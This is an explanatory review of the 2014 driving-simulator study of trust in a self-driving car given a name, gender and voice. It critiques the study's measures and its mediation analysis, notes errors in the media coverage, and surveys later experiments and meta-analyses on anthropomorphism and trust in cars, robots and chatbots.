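# "The Mind in the Machine": The 2014 Study of Trust in a Humanlike Self-Driving Car

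## What was thought about humanlike machines before 2014

*The Mind in the Machine*, published in 2014 by the psychologists Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley, reports an experiment in which 100 people used a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car and others sat in a self-driving one. The study is known for comparing a self-driving car that had a name, a gender and a voice with the same car without them. The car with these features scored higher on a combined measure of trust, and people blamed it less when another car hit it. The psychologists expected both results based on earlier research on how people perceive minds and how they treat machines.

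### Seeing a mind in a machine

Waytz and colleagues use "anthropomorphism" to mean inferring that something nonhuman has distinctively human characteristics, above all a mind that can think and feel. This is narrower than the everyday use, which covers almost any likeness to people, such as headlights that look like eyes or a storm with a first name. Under their definition, noticing that a robot has a face is not enough. A designer can add humanlike features to a machine without leading users to perceive a mind in it, and people can also perceive a mind without any added features, as when a driver pleads with a cold engine.

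The division of mind into thinking and feeling comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), which reports an online survey about 13 characters, including a baby, an adult man, a dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey had the respondent compare all 78 possible pairs on one question, such as which character was better able to feel pain. The 2,399 completed surveys covered 18 mental capacities and six personal judgments, such as which character the respondent liked more.

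The researchers then used factor analysis, which reduces many correlated ratings to a few underlying scales, and found two. They called the first experience, meaning the capacity to feel. It included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and seven other capacities, and accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings. They called the second agency, meaning the capacity to think, plan and act. It included self-control, morality, memory, recognizing emotions, planning, communication and thought, and accounted for 8%. Respondents rated God high on agency and low on experience.

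The two scales were related to different moral judgments, so the distinction mattered even though one factor accounted for only 8% of the variation. Respondents' views on which character would deserve more punishment for causing a death correlated strongly with agency (0.82, where 1 is perfect) and only weakly with experience (0.22). Their views on which character it would be more painful to harm correlated strongly with experience (0.85) and weakly with agency (0.26). These correlations are based on only 13 characters, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the contrast is large.

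Weisman, Dweck and Markman later called it premature to conclude that people divide mental life into these two parts (*Rethinking people’s conceptions of mental life*, 2017). The car study does not depend on whether they do, because it used a single score that averaged thinking and feeling.

### When people do it

The philosopher David Hume described a universal human tendency to think of all beings as like ourselves. In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) thought this tendency varied greatly and proposed three causes for the variation.

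The first is "elicited agent knowledge". People know more about people than about anything else, so when something reminds them of a human, they tend to use that knowledge to reason about it. In an article from Chicago Booth, the business school where he teaches, Epley gives the example that adding a voice to a thing makes it seem to have a mind. The car study relied on this cause.

The second, "effectance motivation", is the wish to understand, predict and control what is going on. A car that stalls for no visible reason, for example, may seem to have a will of its own. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (Waytz, 2013) describes several studies that support this idea. People attributed more mind to their computers the more often the computers malfunctioned, and more mind to gadgets and robots that behaved unpredictably. In another experiment, participants who were paid for predicting a robot's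 behavior anthropomorphized it more than those who were not, presumably because they were trying harder to understand it.

The third cause is "sociality motivation", the desire for company. A lonely person may look for a companion in a pet or a gadget. Epley and others reported in 2008 that people who scored higher on a loneliness questionnaire attributed more human traits to things like Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels that rolls away from its owner.

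That last finding has not held up well. Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024), in *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, repeated the test as a registered report, in which reviewers approve the plan before the results are known. They studied how 885 American participants viewed gadgets, pets and supernatural beings, and found weak to no support for the link with loneliness. This does not rule out the social factor, because the replication dealt with loneliness as a lasting trait, while Epley's team had also run experiments that made people feel lonely temporarily, for instance with films. But the evidence for the social factor is weaker than its standing would suggest. Epley put it first among the three in the Chicago Booth article, and *The imaginary nature of human-AI relationships* (2026) still lists social disconnection among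 the main causes of people anthropomorphizing robots and chatbots.

This only slightly weakens the car study, because the experiment varied the car's features and did not test whether lonely people responded differently. Xiao and colleagues' result on effectance fits the theory, since people anthropomorphized a gadget more when it seemed less controllable.

### Social habits without a mind

Nass and Moon (2000) had already offered a rival account in *Machines and Mindlessness*. They reviewed a series of experiments in which people applied social rules to computers "mindlessly", meaning out of habit and without considering whether the rules fit. People applied gender stereotypes to computers and returned favors to them. They were also polite, rating a computer's performance more favorably when the question came from that computer than when it came from a different one.

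Nass and Moon argued that anthropomorphism could not explain these results. Someone can be polite to a computer while knowing that it has no feelings.

There were two accounts of why people might trust a talking car more. Waytz and his coauthors hold that the voice makes the car seem to have a mind, and that this apparent mind makes the car seem capable. If Nass and Moon are right, the voice may simply trigger habits people have toward anyone who speaks, even if they don't believe the car has a mind. An experiment that adds a voice and finds more trust cannot distinguish between these accounts.

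Most of the earlier experiments had this limitation. Pak, Fink and colleagues (2012), in *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance*, gave 45 students and 45 older adults 30 questions about managing diabetes. A third of the participants had no help. The rest had a smartphone app that suggested an answer next to a picture of either gears or a smiling doctor. The suggestions had the same form with either picture, and the app was wrong on 10 of the 30 questions.

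The doctor's picture raised students' stated trust from 4.46 to 5.40 on a seven-point scale but made no difference to older adults' trust (5.20 with the gears, 5.12 with the doctor). Yet both age groups relied more on the app when it showed the doctor. The reliance scale ran from 1, for rejecting the app's advice outright, to 4, for accepting it without taking a 30-second penalty to look at the alternatives. Students' reliance rose from 2.98 to 3.29 and older adults' from 3.09 to 3.34.

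Pak and colleagues offered some guesses about why the picture changed what older people did but not what they said. One was that a doctor in her mid-twenties was too unlike the older participants to move their trust. With about 15 people in each group, the result could also be due to chance. Waytz and colleagues objected that studies of this kind never measured whether the picture made anyone perceive a mind, so the studies could not explain why it worked on some people and not on others.

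The effects in this literature were also small and sometimes negative. Pak's team cited a 2007 meta-analysis of 25 studies, by Yee and others, in which giving an interface a face correlated at only 0.16 with people's subjective ratings. They also cited a 1999 experiment in which people made worse social judgments of more humanlike computer partners.

In *Who Sees Human?* (2010), Waytz, John Cacioppo and Epley built a questionnaire that measures how readily a person anthropomorphizes in general. High scorers were more willing to trust technology in hypothetical scenarios. This links trust to perceived mind, but only as a correlation. People who see minds in gadgets may differ from other people in many ways, and any of those differences could explain their trust.

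Waytz, Heafner and Epley saw a gap between these two kinds of study. Nobody had changed a machine's humanlike features, measured how much of a mind people then perceived in it, and tested whether that perception explained their trust in the machine.

### Trust in what?

Waytz and colleagues draw on earlier work that divides trust into beliefs that someone is benevolent, honest, predictable or competent. They make a prediction only about competence, meaning confidence that a machine will do its job well. They illustrate the difference with a "warbot", a robot built to kill. If it seems able to think and plan, people should trust its competence more, expecting it to be deadlier, but they should also find it more sinister.

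This choice fits the two kinds of mental capacity, agency and experience. In their 2010 review, *Causes and consequences of mind perception*, Waytz, Gray and colleagues matched agency with competence and experience with warmth, the two main qualities on which people judge each other. Being able to feel hunger or joy does not make anyone a better driver, so the argument for trusting a mindful car depends almost entirely on agency, even though the 2014 study's definition of anthropomorphism also includes feeling.

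Engineers who study automation also ask how much trust a machine deserves. In *Trust in automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See argued that people respond to technology socially, and that trust guides their reliance on it when a system is too complex to understand fully. They call it misuse when people rely on automation inappropriately and disuse when people reject what it can do. Calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the machine is, avoids both. In *The more you know* (2019), Kraus et al. apply the idea to cars, noting that a distrustful driver keeps driving when the automation would drive more safely, while an overtrusting one endangers everybody on the road.

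"The Mind in the Machine" is mainly concerned with the risk that people won't use self-driving cars. It cites a forecast that 75% of vehicles on the road would be self-driving by 2040, and notes that even the best technology is of little benefit if nobody will use it. The concern is fair, but a name and a voice do not improve a car's driving. If they raise trust, they raise it equally for a good car and a bad one, and whether that helps depends on how much people already trusted the car.

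### From features to trust

"The Mind in the Machine" predicted that a name, a gender and a voice would first bring the idea of a person to mind, which would make it easier to perceive a mind in the car. People were expected to see more of a mind in a self-driving car than in an ordinary one, and more still in a self-driving car with humanlike features.

"The Mind in the Machine" predicted that people would expect a machine to be more competent if it seemed to have a mind. The prediction drew on research about how people judge each other. People hold others more responsible for successes achieved with awareness, foresight and planning than for things done mindlessly, and they often take intentional behavior as a sign of skill. A patient, for example, would trust a thoughtful doctor more than a thoughtless one. Likewise, a car that seems to think and to sense its surroundings should seem better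 able to drive through traffic.

Last, expected competence should produce trust. This step is close to true by definition, since trust here means confidence in competence, and the study did not measure the two separately. The argument depends mostly on the step before it, which is less secure than the example of the doctor suggests. In the studies of effectance, people saw the most mind in computers that kept breaking down, and such computers are unreliable. Perceived mind can plausibly raise trust when two machines perform equally well, but it need not do so when people infer the mind from bad performance.

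To test the chain, the authors planned a mediation analysis, which asks whether one variable affects another through a third. It splits the effect of the features on trust into two parts:

total effect = direct effect + (a × b)

Here a is how much the features raise perceived mind, and b is how much trust rises with each extra point of perceived mind when the features stay the same. Suppose the features add 2 points of perceived mind, and each point goes with 0.3 points more trust. Then 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 points of the features' effect on trust run through perceived mind, and the rest is direct. Researchers commonly use bootstrapping to judge whether a × b could be due to chance. They draw thousands of new samples from their data, recalculate a × b each time, and check whether the middle 95% of the results excludes zero.

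If Nass and Moon's account were complete, the product should be near zero, because habit would produce the effect without any perceived mind. A product above zero is weaker evidence for the study's proposed causal chain than it may seem, because an experimenter can randomly assign people to a car with a voice but not to perceive a mind in it. Someone who already feels safe in the car might rate it as smarter for that reason, which would also make the product positive.

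### Why a mindful car might get less blame

The prediction about blame is harder to derive, because most of the earlier research pointed the other way. In the survey by Gray and colleagues, respondents thought characters with more agency deserved more punishment. In their 2010 review, Waytz, Gray and colleagues wrote that people assign moral responsibility to whatever they think capable of agency. In *Who Sees Human?*, how strongly people tended to anthropomorphize predicted how much responsibility they placed on an agent and how much they trusted it. This work alone suggests that a car that seems to have a mind should get more blame after a crash, and some later experiments did find that perceived agency raises blame.

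Waytz and colleagues reached the opposite prediction by considering a second party. They cited older studies showing that when two people might be responsible, the one who seems more competent tends to get the credit for a success, and the one who seems less competent tends to get the blame for a failure. If another driver pulls out and hits a car that seems competent, it is natural to blame only the other driver. If the car seems like a mindless mechanism, people may wonder whether a better driver would have got out of the way.

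The argument depends on someone else being plainly at fault, so the authors designed a virtually unavoidable accident that the other vehicle clearly caused. They said that if the car could have avoided the crash, they would instead have predicted that a car that seemed to have a mind would get more credit for avoiding it. They made no prediction about a crash caused by the self-driving car itself, where no other driver could be blamed.

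## The 2014 driving-simulator experiment and how it was reported

General Motors helped fund the experiment with a grant, as did Chicago Booth, Epley's business school. In *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2*, Epley told interviewer Evan Nesterak that nearly all carmakers were designing self-driving cars and that their main challenge was getting people to use them. General Motors therefore had a commercial interest in ways to raise trust, which is a reason to check the numbers closely but not evidence of a problem with them.

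### The procedure

Waytz and colleagues had 100 people, 52 of them women, use a National Advanced Driving Simulator in downtown Chicago. Their average age was 26. The simulator seems to have been convincing, because Waytz recalled in Slate (2014) that he looked over his left shoulder to change lanes while trying it out.

The experimenter attached heart-rate equipment to the participants and randomly assigned each to one of three conditions. In the Normal condition, participants drove the car themselves. In the Agentic condition, the car could control its own steering and speed when participants switched this on with buttons on the steering wheel. In the Anthropomorphic condition, the same self-driving car also had a female gender, a voice and the name Iris. Epley pointed out to Nesterak that Iris is "Siri" backwards.

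People in both self-driving cars heard nearly the same script, which described the car's features, suggested when to use them and announced what was about to happen. In the Agentic condition, the experimenter read it aloud. In the Anthropomorphic condition, recordings of a human voice, presented as Iris, played at set times, with the wording changed where necessary.

Participants first answered questions about their driving history and their general tendency to anthropomorphize, which turned out to be similar across the groups. The two self-driving groups then drove a short practice course. After that, all participants drove two courses of about six minutes each.

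Between the two courses they filled in a questionnaire:

- Four items measured perceived mind. They asked people to rate the car's intelligence and its ability to "feel" its surroundings, to anticipate events and to plan a route.
- Four measured liking, such as how enjoyable the drive was and how much people would like to own such a car.
- Eight measured self-reported trust, including how safe people would feel if they owned the car, how far they trusted it in light and heavy traffic, and how willing they were to give up control to it.

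On the second course, another vehicle pulled quickly in front of the participant's car on a rural highway and struck its right side. Only one person, in the Normal condition, avoided the crash. In Slate, Waytz described a different crash, in which a car backed out of a driveway on a residential course. The other driver is at fault in both versions, so the discrepancy probably doesn't matter much for the results.

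Waytz and his coauthors reasoned that people who trusted their car would stay calmer in the collision. They compared each person's heart rate in the 20 seconds after the collision with a 45-second baseline from earlier in the session. They also had 42 undergraduates watch videos of the participants and rate how startled they looked. The researchers reversed the two measures and averaged them to get a score for behavioral trust. They recorded skin conductance too, but movement during driving spoiled the signal.

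Participants answered questions about blame last. For three of the six items in the blame score, they rated how responsible the car, its designers and the company that developed it were for the accident. For the other three, they imagined the same accident in the real world with a different driver in their car, and rated how strongly they felt that the car should be destroyed, its engineer punished and the company punished. They also rated their own responsibility and whether the imagined driver of their car should go to jail, but these ratings did not count towards the score. None of the questions covered the other driver, who caused the crash.

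### The results

Perceived mind is on a scale from 0 to 10. The other scores are standardized, so 0 is roughly the average of all participants, and a negative score means below average, not distrustful. The last column compares the two self-driving cars. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations (about 0.2 is considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large), and p is the probability of a difference at least that large if the features had no effect.

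| Measure | Normal | Agentic | Anthropomorphic | Anthropomorphic against Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived mind | 2.63 | 5.86 | 7.30 | d = 0.65, p = .002 |
| Liking | −0.49 | 0.18 | 0.30 | p = .55 |
| Overall trust | −0.52 | 0.09 | 0.41 | d = 0.48, p = .02 |
| Self-reported trust | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 | p = .14 |
| Behavioral trust | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 | d = 0.68, p = .001 |
| Blame | −0.60 | 0.47 | 0.11 | d = 0.44, p = .03 |

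The published values of d are probably too low. They match the results of a formula for comparing two groups, but with the combined sample size of all three groups. Correcting this gives effects of about 0.57 on overall trust, 0.82 on behavioral trust and 0.53 on blame.

Self-driving made a bigger difference than Iris did on most measures. People saw far more of a mind in the plain self-driving car than in the ordinary one (d = 1.44), liked it more (0.67) and reported trusting it more (0.98). But they were no calmer in the crash than people who drove themselves (p = .56). People whose car had Iris were calmer than both other groups.

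Waytz and colleagues write in the abstract that trust rose as the car acquired more humanlike features. Only the overall trust score followed this pattern at each step. Self-reported trust rose significantly when the car drove itself but not when it was also presented as Iris, while behavioral trust rose only when the car was presented as Iris.

Participants blamed the plain self-driving car much more than the ordinary car (d = 1.29). They blamed Iris less than the plain self-driving car but still more than the ordinary one (d = 0.85), so the humanlike features removed about a third of the blame that came with self-driving. Waytz and colleagues did not find the comparison with the ordinary car very interesting, since nobody can hold an object with no agency responsible for anything.

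The blame scores are standardized, so they don't show whether people blamed any of the cars much. It's also unclear from the lower score who was blamed less, since four of the six items are about the people and the company behind the car.

### Where the difference in trust comes from

Waytz and colleagues acknowledge one limitation. They could not create a uniform accident that participants' own cars clearly caused, so they could not determine exactly how perceived mind relates to responsibility. The calculations and objections that follow are inferences from their published method and figures, not points they make.

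The overall trust score averages ten items, eight from the questionnaire and two from the crash. The gap between the two self-driving cars is therefore roughly

0.8 × (0.41 − 0.18) + 0.2 × (0.39 + 0.35) = 0.18 + 0.15 = 0.33

The published gap is 0.32, and rounding and missing answers presumably explain the difference. Behavioral trust makes up a fifth of the score but accounts for about 45% of the gap. Without it, only the questionnaire result remains, and that result is not significant.

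With this weighting, the finding depends heavily on whether staying calm in a crash is a good measure of trust. The weighting doesn't seem to have been chosen to make the result look stronger, since giving the questionnaire and the crash equal weight would have produced a larger gap.

There are reasons to doubt that calm was a sign of trust. Heart rate and startle correlated at only 0.28, so they share about 8% of their variation, and Waytz and colleagues don't give separate results for the two. Calm could also have other causes, since a recorded voice might be soothing, or an experimenter talking to the driver might be unnerving. People also said they trusted the plain self-driving car much more than the ordinary one, yet they were no calmer in it, which is odd if calm reflects trust.

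The questionnaire result is weak evidence that Iris made no difference to stated trust. With about 33 people per group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was around d = 0.7 or larger. The data on self-reported trust are consistent with anything from a slight decrease to an increase more than twice as large as the one observed. The significant effects may also be too large, because effects that reach significance in small studies tend to be overestimates.

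### Was it the perceived mind?

The car's name, gender and voice always came together, so nobody can tell from this experiment which of them mattered. The wording of the voice instructions may also have mattered, since Epley told Nesterak that the team wrote them to convey foresight, as a GPS device does when it describes the road ahead.

This complicates the measure of perceived mind, because on one of its four items participants rated how well the car could anticipate what was about to happen. The car announced upcoming events in the Anthropomorphic condition, while a person announced them in the Agentic condition. Participants could reasonably have rated Iris higher because they had heard the car anticipate events, without thinking of it as like a person.

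The other items have a similar problem. An ordinary navigation system can plan a route, and a car with sensors in some sense "feels" what is around it. None of the items asked about emotions or pain, so the score hardly measures what Gray and colleagues called experience. Both it and the trust score measure something close to competence, so they would probably correlate even among people who see the car as only a machine.

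The mediation analysis has a separate weakness. Waytz and colleagues coded the Normal condition as 0, the Agentic as 1 and the Anthropomorphic as 2, and drew 20,000 bootstrap samples. The 95% interval for the part of the effect mediated by perceived mind was 0.31 to 0.55, which excluded zero.

But this coding mixes the effect of Iris with the effect of self-driving. Perceived mind rose by 4.67 points from the Normal to the Anthropomorphic condition, and self-driving alone accounted for 3.23 of those points. It also accounted for about two thirds of the rise in overall trust. People will call a car that steers itself smarter than one that doesn't, and trust it more to drive. That could push the interval above zero even if the name, gender and voice had no effect.

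A better analysis would leave out the Normal condition and test whether perceived mind explains the difference between the two self-driving cars. Waytz and colleagues don't report one, so they can't rule out Nass and Moon's account, in which people respond socially to a voice out of habit.

### Was the extra trust warranted?

The two self-driving cars drove equally well, and their reliability never varied. The experiment therefore can't show whether Iris brought people closer to calibrated trust or made them trust the car too much.

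People looked away from the simulator for 2.7% of the second course with Iris and 2.8% with the plain self-driving car, so Iris did not make them less watchful. This is only a little reassuring, because twelve minutes in a simulator is not long enough for most people to get complacent. "The Mind in the Machine" doesn't report how long people left the self-driving features switched on, which would be a more direct sign of reliance.

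### What the coverage got wrong

Waytz and colleagues published the study in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, and it soon reached a wider audience. In a May 2014 blog post, *Talk to Me, Iris*, Simanaitis mentions finding it through the Editors' Choice column in *Science*.

Many accounts overstated what participants said about their trust. The Association for Psychological Science wrote in *Making Self-Driving Cars More Human May Gain Drivers’ Trust* that the Iris group "reported more trust in their vehicle" than both other groups. The group did report more trust than the ordinary-car group, but its difference from the plain self-driving car group was not significant. Jaffe (2014), in *Cars Are Social Actors*, was more careful and compared the Iris group's self-reports only with those of the ordinary-car group.

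The researchers themselves encouraged the mistake. They wrote in the article's discussion section that people with Iris "reported trusting their vehicle even more" than people with the plain self-driving car. The journal's highlights, which Bownds (2014) reproduced in *Wave of the future*, list self-reports among the measures that reflect trust, without mentioning the non-significant comparison. Epley also told Nesterak that people tended to report trusting the car most in the Anthropomorphic condition, and that they blamed it less than in the other conditions, although they actually blamed it more than people with the ordinary car blamed theirs.

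Simanaitis wrote that Iris made people like the car more, and Waytz wrote in Slate that people enjoyed the drive more the more humanlike the car was. But "The Mind in the Machine" gives no separate result for enjoyment, and the liking score that includes it barely differed between the two self-driving cars.

Writers also credited different features. Bownds described the experiment as a test of giving cars a voice. The Association for Psychological Science credited qualities "as simple as a name and a gender". Jaffe wrote that certain features help, "especially a face", although Iris had no face. Chicago Booth named all three of Iris's features and wrote that they were enough for riders to see more than a mindless machine. But the plain self-driving car, which had none of them, scored 5.86 out of 10 for perceived mind.

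BizEd (2014), a magazine about business education, wrote that the Iris group trusted their cars more even when the cars were in an accident. That fits the heart-rate and startle data, but participants answered the trust questions before the crash, so the study doesn't show whether their stated trust stayed higher afterward. The trade outlet CBT News got the design wrong. It said participants had the option of three simulators and overwhelmingly preferred one, but each person used a single car chosen at random.

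*In Age of Autonomous Vehicles, Talking Cars Reassure Drivers*, a blog post by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, says that giving a self-driving car a human name and voice made people "four times as likely" to trust it. The post refers readers to a *Chicago Tribune* story, and it's unclear whether the newspaper or the law firm introduced the figure. It can't have come directly from "The Mind in the Machine", which reports average scores, not how many people trusted their car.

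One guess is that somebody divided the overall trust score for Iris (0.41) by the score for the plain self-driving car (0.09), which gives about 4.6. That ratio would be meaningless, because zero on a standardized scale is the average score of the people in the study. With a different zero point, the same gap could give a much larger or smaller ratio.

The study had 706 citations as of February 2024, according to Exaly's *Adam Waytz* (2024), a publication list from a scholarly index. Of the 54 papers by Waytz on the list, only *On seeing human* had more.

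## Later tests of trust and the advice to designers, 2014 to 2026

### The advice in 2014

Waytz told Jaffe in June 2014 that "simple cues will work," because a voice, a name and a gender had been enough for people in the experiment to assume a lot of humanity in the car. For robots in general, he also recommended a face, preferably a cute one. He thought people would very readily see something human in Google's prototype self-driving car, whose front looked like a smiling face.

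Epley put more weight on the voice. He told Nesterak that people rate a speaker as more thoughtful and rational when they hear the words than when they read a transcript. Variation in pitch was the vocal feature most strongly correlated with seeming thoughtful, intelligent and able to feel. He also said that somebody might one day design a phone that was "the social equivalent of heroin", and he doubted that this would be good for the world.

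The advice to designers is based on the claims that simple cues make people see something humanlike in a machine and that people then trust the machine more. The experiments below test parts of this argument with other machines and other features, and none is a direct replication of the 2014 study.

### Assistants in cars

In *Driving With Agents* (2022), Cheng, Meng and colleagues also used a driving simulator, but their 116 participants drove the car themselves. During the ten-minute drive they asked a voice assistant to find music, change the route and send a message, while an experimenter secretly controlled its replies. For some participants the assistant was only a head, and for others it also had a body, arms and legs. It appeared either on a screen or as a small figure on the dashboard. All four versions had the same female voice and facial expressions.

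Neither a fuller body nor physical presence made an overall difference to trust, but the effect of presence depended on the body. Participants rated how credible, accurate and trustworthy the system was on a seven-point scale. The full-bodied assistant averaged 6.38 on the screen and 5.90 on the dashboard, a significant difference. The head alone averaged 6.10 on the screen and 6.31 on the dashboard, a difference that could be due to chance. People also felt less in control with the full-bodied figure on the dashboard than on the screen (5.50 against 6.13), and a mediation analysis linked this to their lower trust. Cheng and colleagues think the figure came across as another person who wanted to take over the driving.

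That explanation may not apply to Iris, because people in the self-driving car could already hand over the steering. The differences are also small, each version had about 29 people, and scores were near the top of the scale. Still, adding a body went with slightly higher trust on the screen and slightly lower trust on the dashboard, so "make it more humanlike" is too crude a rule for designers.

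Cheng and colleagues also report that the fuller body raised trust among people who knew little about in-car systems and made no difference to people who knew a lot. They suggest that humanlike features work in self-driving cars because few people have experience of such cars. If so, the effect should fade as the cars become common. But the regression behind this result uses the on-screen assistant as its baseline, so the estimate strictly applies only to that assistant. The same coefficients imply almost no effect for the dashboard figure, even among people who knew little about in-car systems.

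Zieger, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents*, varied how well a humanlike assistant performed. Their 48 participants sat in a simulated car that drove itself but sometimes asked them to take over. Two small humanoid robots, each with a name, took turns telling them what was coming up. One was always right, while the other got a third of its information wrong, for example by announcing heavy rain when there was fog. Beforehand, the participants spent 12 minutes on writing meant to put them in a happy, angry or neutral mood.

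Happy people with the reliable robot reported more affective trust, or trust based on an emotional bond, than angry or neutral people with the unreliable one. They also took over the driving more smoothly. But cognitive trust, which is based on evidence of ability, did not differ significantly, even though one robot was wrong a third of the time. This suggests that questionnaires in small simulator studies can miss expected differences in trust, as the one in 2014 may have done.

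The participants did notice the errors and saw the reliable robot as more intelligent, according to Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*. So people can infer a better mind from better performance, as well as the reverse.

### Other machines

An experiment by Cockram, Bartlett and McCarley (2023), reported in *Simple manipulations of anthropomorphism fail to induce perceptions of humanness*, did not support the first claim in the 2014 advice. Participants judged whether a hypothetical nuclear reactor was safe or in danger, sometimes alone and sometimes with an automated aid that was right 93% of the time. Some versions of the aid had more humanlike features than others. The experiment found no evidence that participants perceived these versions as more humanlike, and participants neither trusted them more nor performed better with them.

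This result is weak evidence about whether perceiving a mind leads to trust, because the features never made people perceive one. It does suggest that designers can't rely on simple cues.

Participants did notice the humanlike cues in an experiment by Carter, Loft and Visser (2023), reported in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*. They borrowed the name, sex and voice from the 2014 study and gave them to SAM, an aid for identifying ships through a submarine's periscope. For each of 96 pictures, 98 undergraduates decided whether to accept SAM's advice about the type of ship and its heading. SAM was right about all of the pictures in clear weather, half of those in haze and none of those in fog, which made it right for half of the pictures overall.

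SAM had a name and a voice for every participant, but the researchers varied its appearance and intonation. It appeared as either a humanoid robot or a camera lens. Its pitch stayed flat, rose and fell at random, or changed with its accuracy, falling when SAM was right and rising, as in a question, on whichever detail it got wrong.

Participants rated the robot as more humanlike than the lens, and both voices that varied in pitch as more humanlike than the monotone. Which picture they saw had no detectable effect on trust. People who heard the meaningful changes in pitch trusted SAM more than those who heard the monotone or the random changes. They were also better at judging when to accept its advice, and more confident when they did. So Epley was right that changes in pitch make a voice seem more human, but they raised trust only when they were meaningful.

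It's less clear that the voice had to be humanlike. A light beside the doubtful detail might have worked just as well, and the theory Carter and colleagues were testing predicts the same benefit from any signal that helps people anticipate errors. SAM's pitch also flagged all its mistakes, which a real system couldn't do.

*Talking body* (Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues, 2024) analyzed answers from a much larger sample of 785 people, who had each watched a three-minute video of a travel assistant called Otto helping a customer plan a vacation. Otto was either a smart speaker or a humanoid robot, and had one of four voices, including a basic text-to-speech program and a real person. The body and the voice both affected how humanlike Otto seemed, but neither affected trust, whether the questions were about competence, benevolence and integrity or about functionality, helpfulness and reliability.

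Nearly 400 people saw each robot body, so the researchers had a good chance of detecting even a small effect of appearance. But the viewers had nothing at stake, since they were watching someone else's booking go well. Every Otto also had a name and could talk, so the experiment can't show what happens when a silent machine gets a voice.

### What the averages show

The meta-analyses are more favorable to humanlike design than these experiments. In 2021 the psychologists Eileen Roesler, Dietrich Manzey and Linda Onnasch combined 78 studies of people and robots, with about 6,000 participants. Haresamudram and colleagues describe humanlike design as having a medium-sized positive effect in that analysis, both overall and on trust. But Roesler told the German science news service idw that some findings suggest the effects "are not ubiquitous".

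Zhou, Zhao and Zhao (2025) combined 62 studies with 18,878 participants in a newer meta-analysis, *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust*. They found a moderate positive correlation between humanlike features and trust. The correlation was stronger for agents without a physical body than for robots, which fits the poor results for the full-bodied figure on Cheng's dashboard. It was also stronger when people interacted with the agent remotely and when the agent was more like a servant than a collaborator.

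Some of the gap between the averages and the individual experiments may come from mixing experiments with studies that only show correlations. The review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* covers five studies of humanlike qualities, which offer some support for this explanation. Four were experiments with mixed results, and several of those found no effect on trust or only a conditional one. The fifth looked at people who already used a virtual assistant and found that those who saw it as more humanlike had more trust in its integrity.

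Participants may also behave as they think the experimenters want. Carter and colleagues note a concern expressed in the 2007 meta-analysis of humanlike faces that such behavior might largely explain its small positive effects. Someone introduced to a car called Iris could also guess what the experimenters wanted.

The averages are still evidence that humanlike features often go with more trust, but they are a poor guide to any one product because the effect seems to depend on the feature, the task and the user.

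### Chatbots

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments, in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*. They first had 1,100 people in ten countries chat for about four minutes with GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, about everyday topics such as food. Afterward, 75% rated the chatbot at least somewhat conscious. But when people explained in their own words what had made it seem human or not, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation and fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Rating scales, which the 2014 study also used to measure perceived mind, can apparently lead people to report a mind that they wouldn't have brought up themselves.

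The researchers varied the chatbot's design in a second experiment, with 400 people in each of six countries. One set of changes gave it a name, a human emoji, informal language and uneven response times. Another made it warmer and had it ask friendly follow-up questions. On a five-point scale, people rated the version with both sets of changes 0.39 points more humanlike than the version with neither.

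Making the chatbot more humanlike did not change how much participants trusted it. In a trust game, where a player normally hands over points in the hope of getting more back, participants could entrust up to 100 points to the chatbot. The most and least humanlike versions received practically the same amount (d = 0.002), and further tests ruled out all but very small effects. The humanlike version did lead people to send more messages (d = 0.25).

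A trust game mostly measures whether people expect a partner to treat them fairly, while the 2014 prediction was about competence. But people also didn't rate the humanlike chatbot as more competent or intelligent, which Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest is why trust stayed the same. Their explanation fits the 2014 theory quite well, because if humanlike features raise trust by making a machine seem more capable, they shouldn't raise it when they only make the machine seem friendlier.

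The differences between countries, which the researchers emphasize, are much less certain. They write in their abstract that perceived humanlikeness rose reliably in every country, yet the effect of the combined design was significant only in Brazil, Germany and the United States, not in Egypt, India or Japan. Brazilians reported more trust in the humanlike chatbot. Japanese participants reported less trust in the version that had a name and informal style but no added warmth. With about 100 people per version in each country and many comparisons, some differences would appear by chance, and the researchers call the country analyses exploratory.

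*Bridging the trust gap*, a meta-analysis of chatbot adoption, also found a cultural difference. Perceived humanlikeness influenced trust more in Eastern cultures and less in more individualistic ones, which doesn't fit the Japanese result. Culture may well matter, but this evidence doesn't justify choosing a chatbot's personality for a whole country.

The chatbots in the six-country experiment used only text. Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026), in *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, tested a voice, which makes their study closer to the 2014 one. They analyzed data from 1,485 American adults who asked what looked like an AI system 20 prepared questions about cooking, travel, careers, health and medication. Everyone could read the scripted answers, and about half also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud. The system called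 itself either "I" or "the system".

The voice made the system seem slightly more humanlike and its answers seem slightly more accurate. It raised the humanlikeness score by at most about half a point out of 25. The choice between "I" and "the system" did not affect that score. Cohn and colleagues report no effect of the voice on how trustworthy people found the system overall, or on whether they would check an answer elsewhere.

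Baby Boomers saw the system as more humanlike than average but rated its answers as less accurate, so people who find a system more humanlike don't always trust it more. The voice led people to rate the answers as more accurate, which brought their ratings closer to the truth because all the answers were correct. But the wording was the same with and without the voice, so the voice might also make wrong answers seem more accurate. The experiment didn't test this.

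### How later researchers cite the 2014 result

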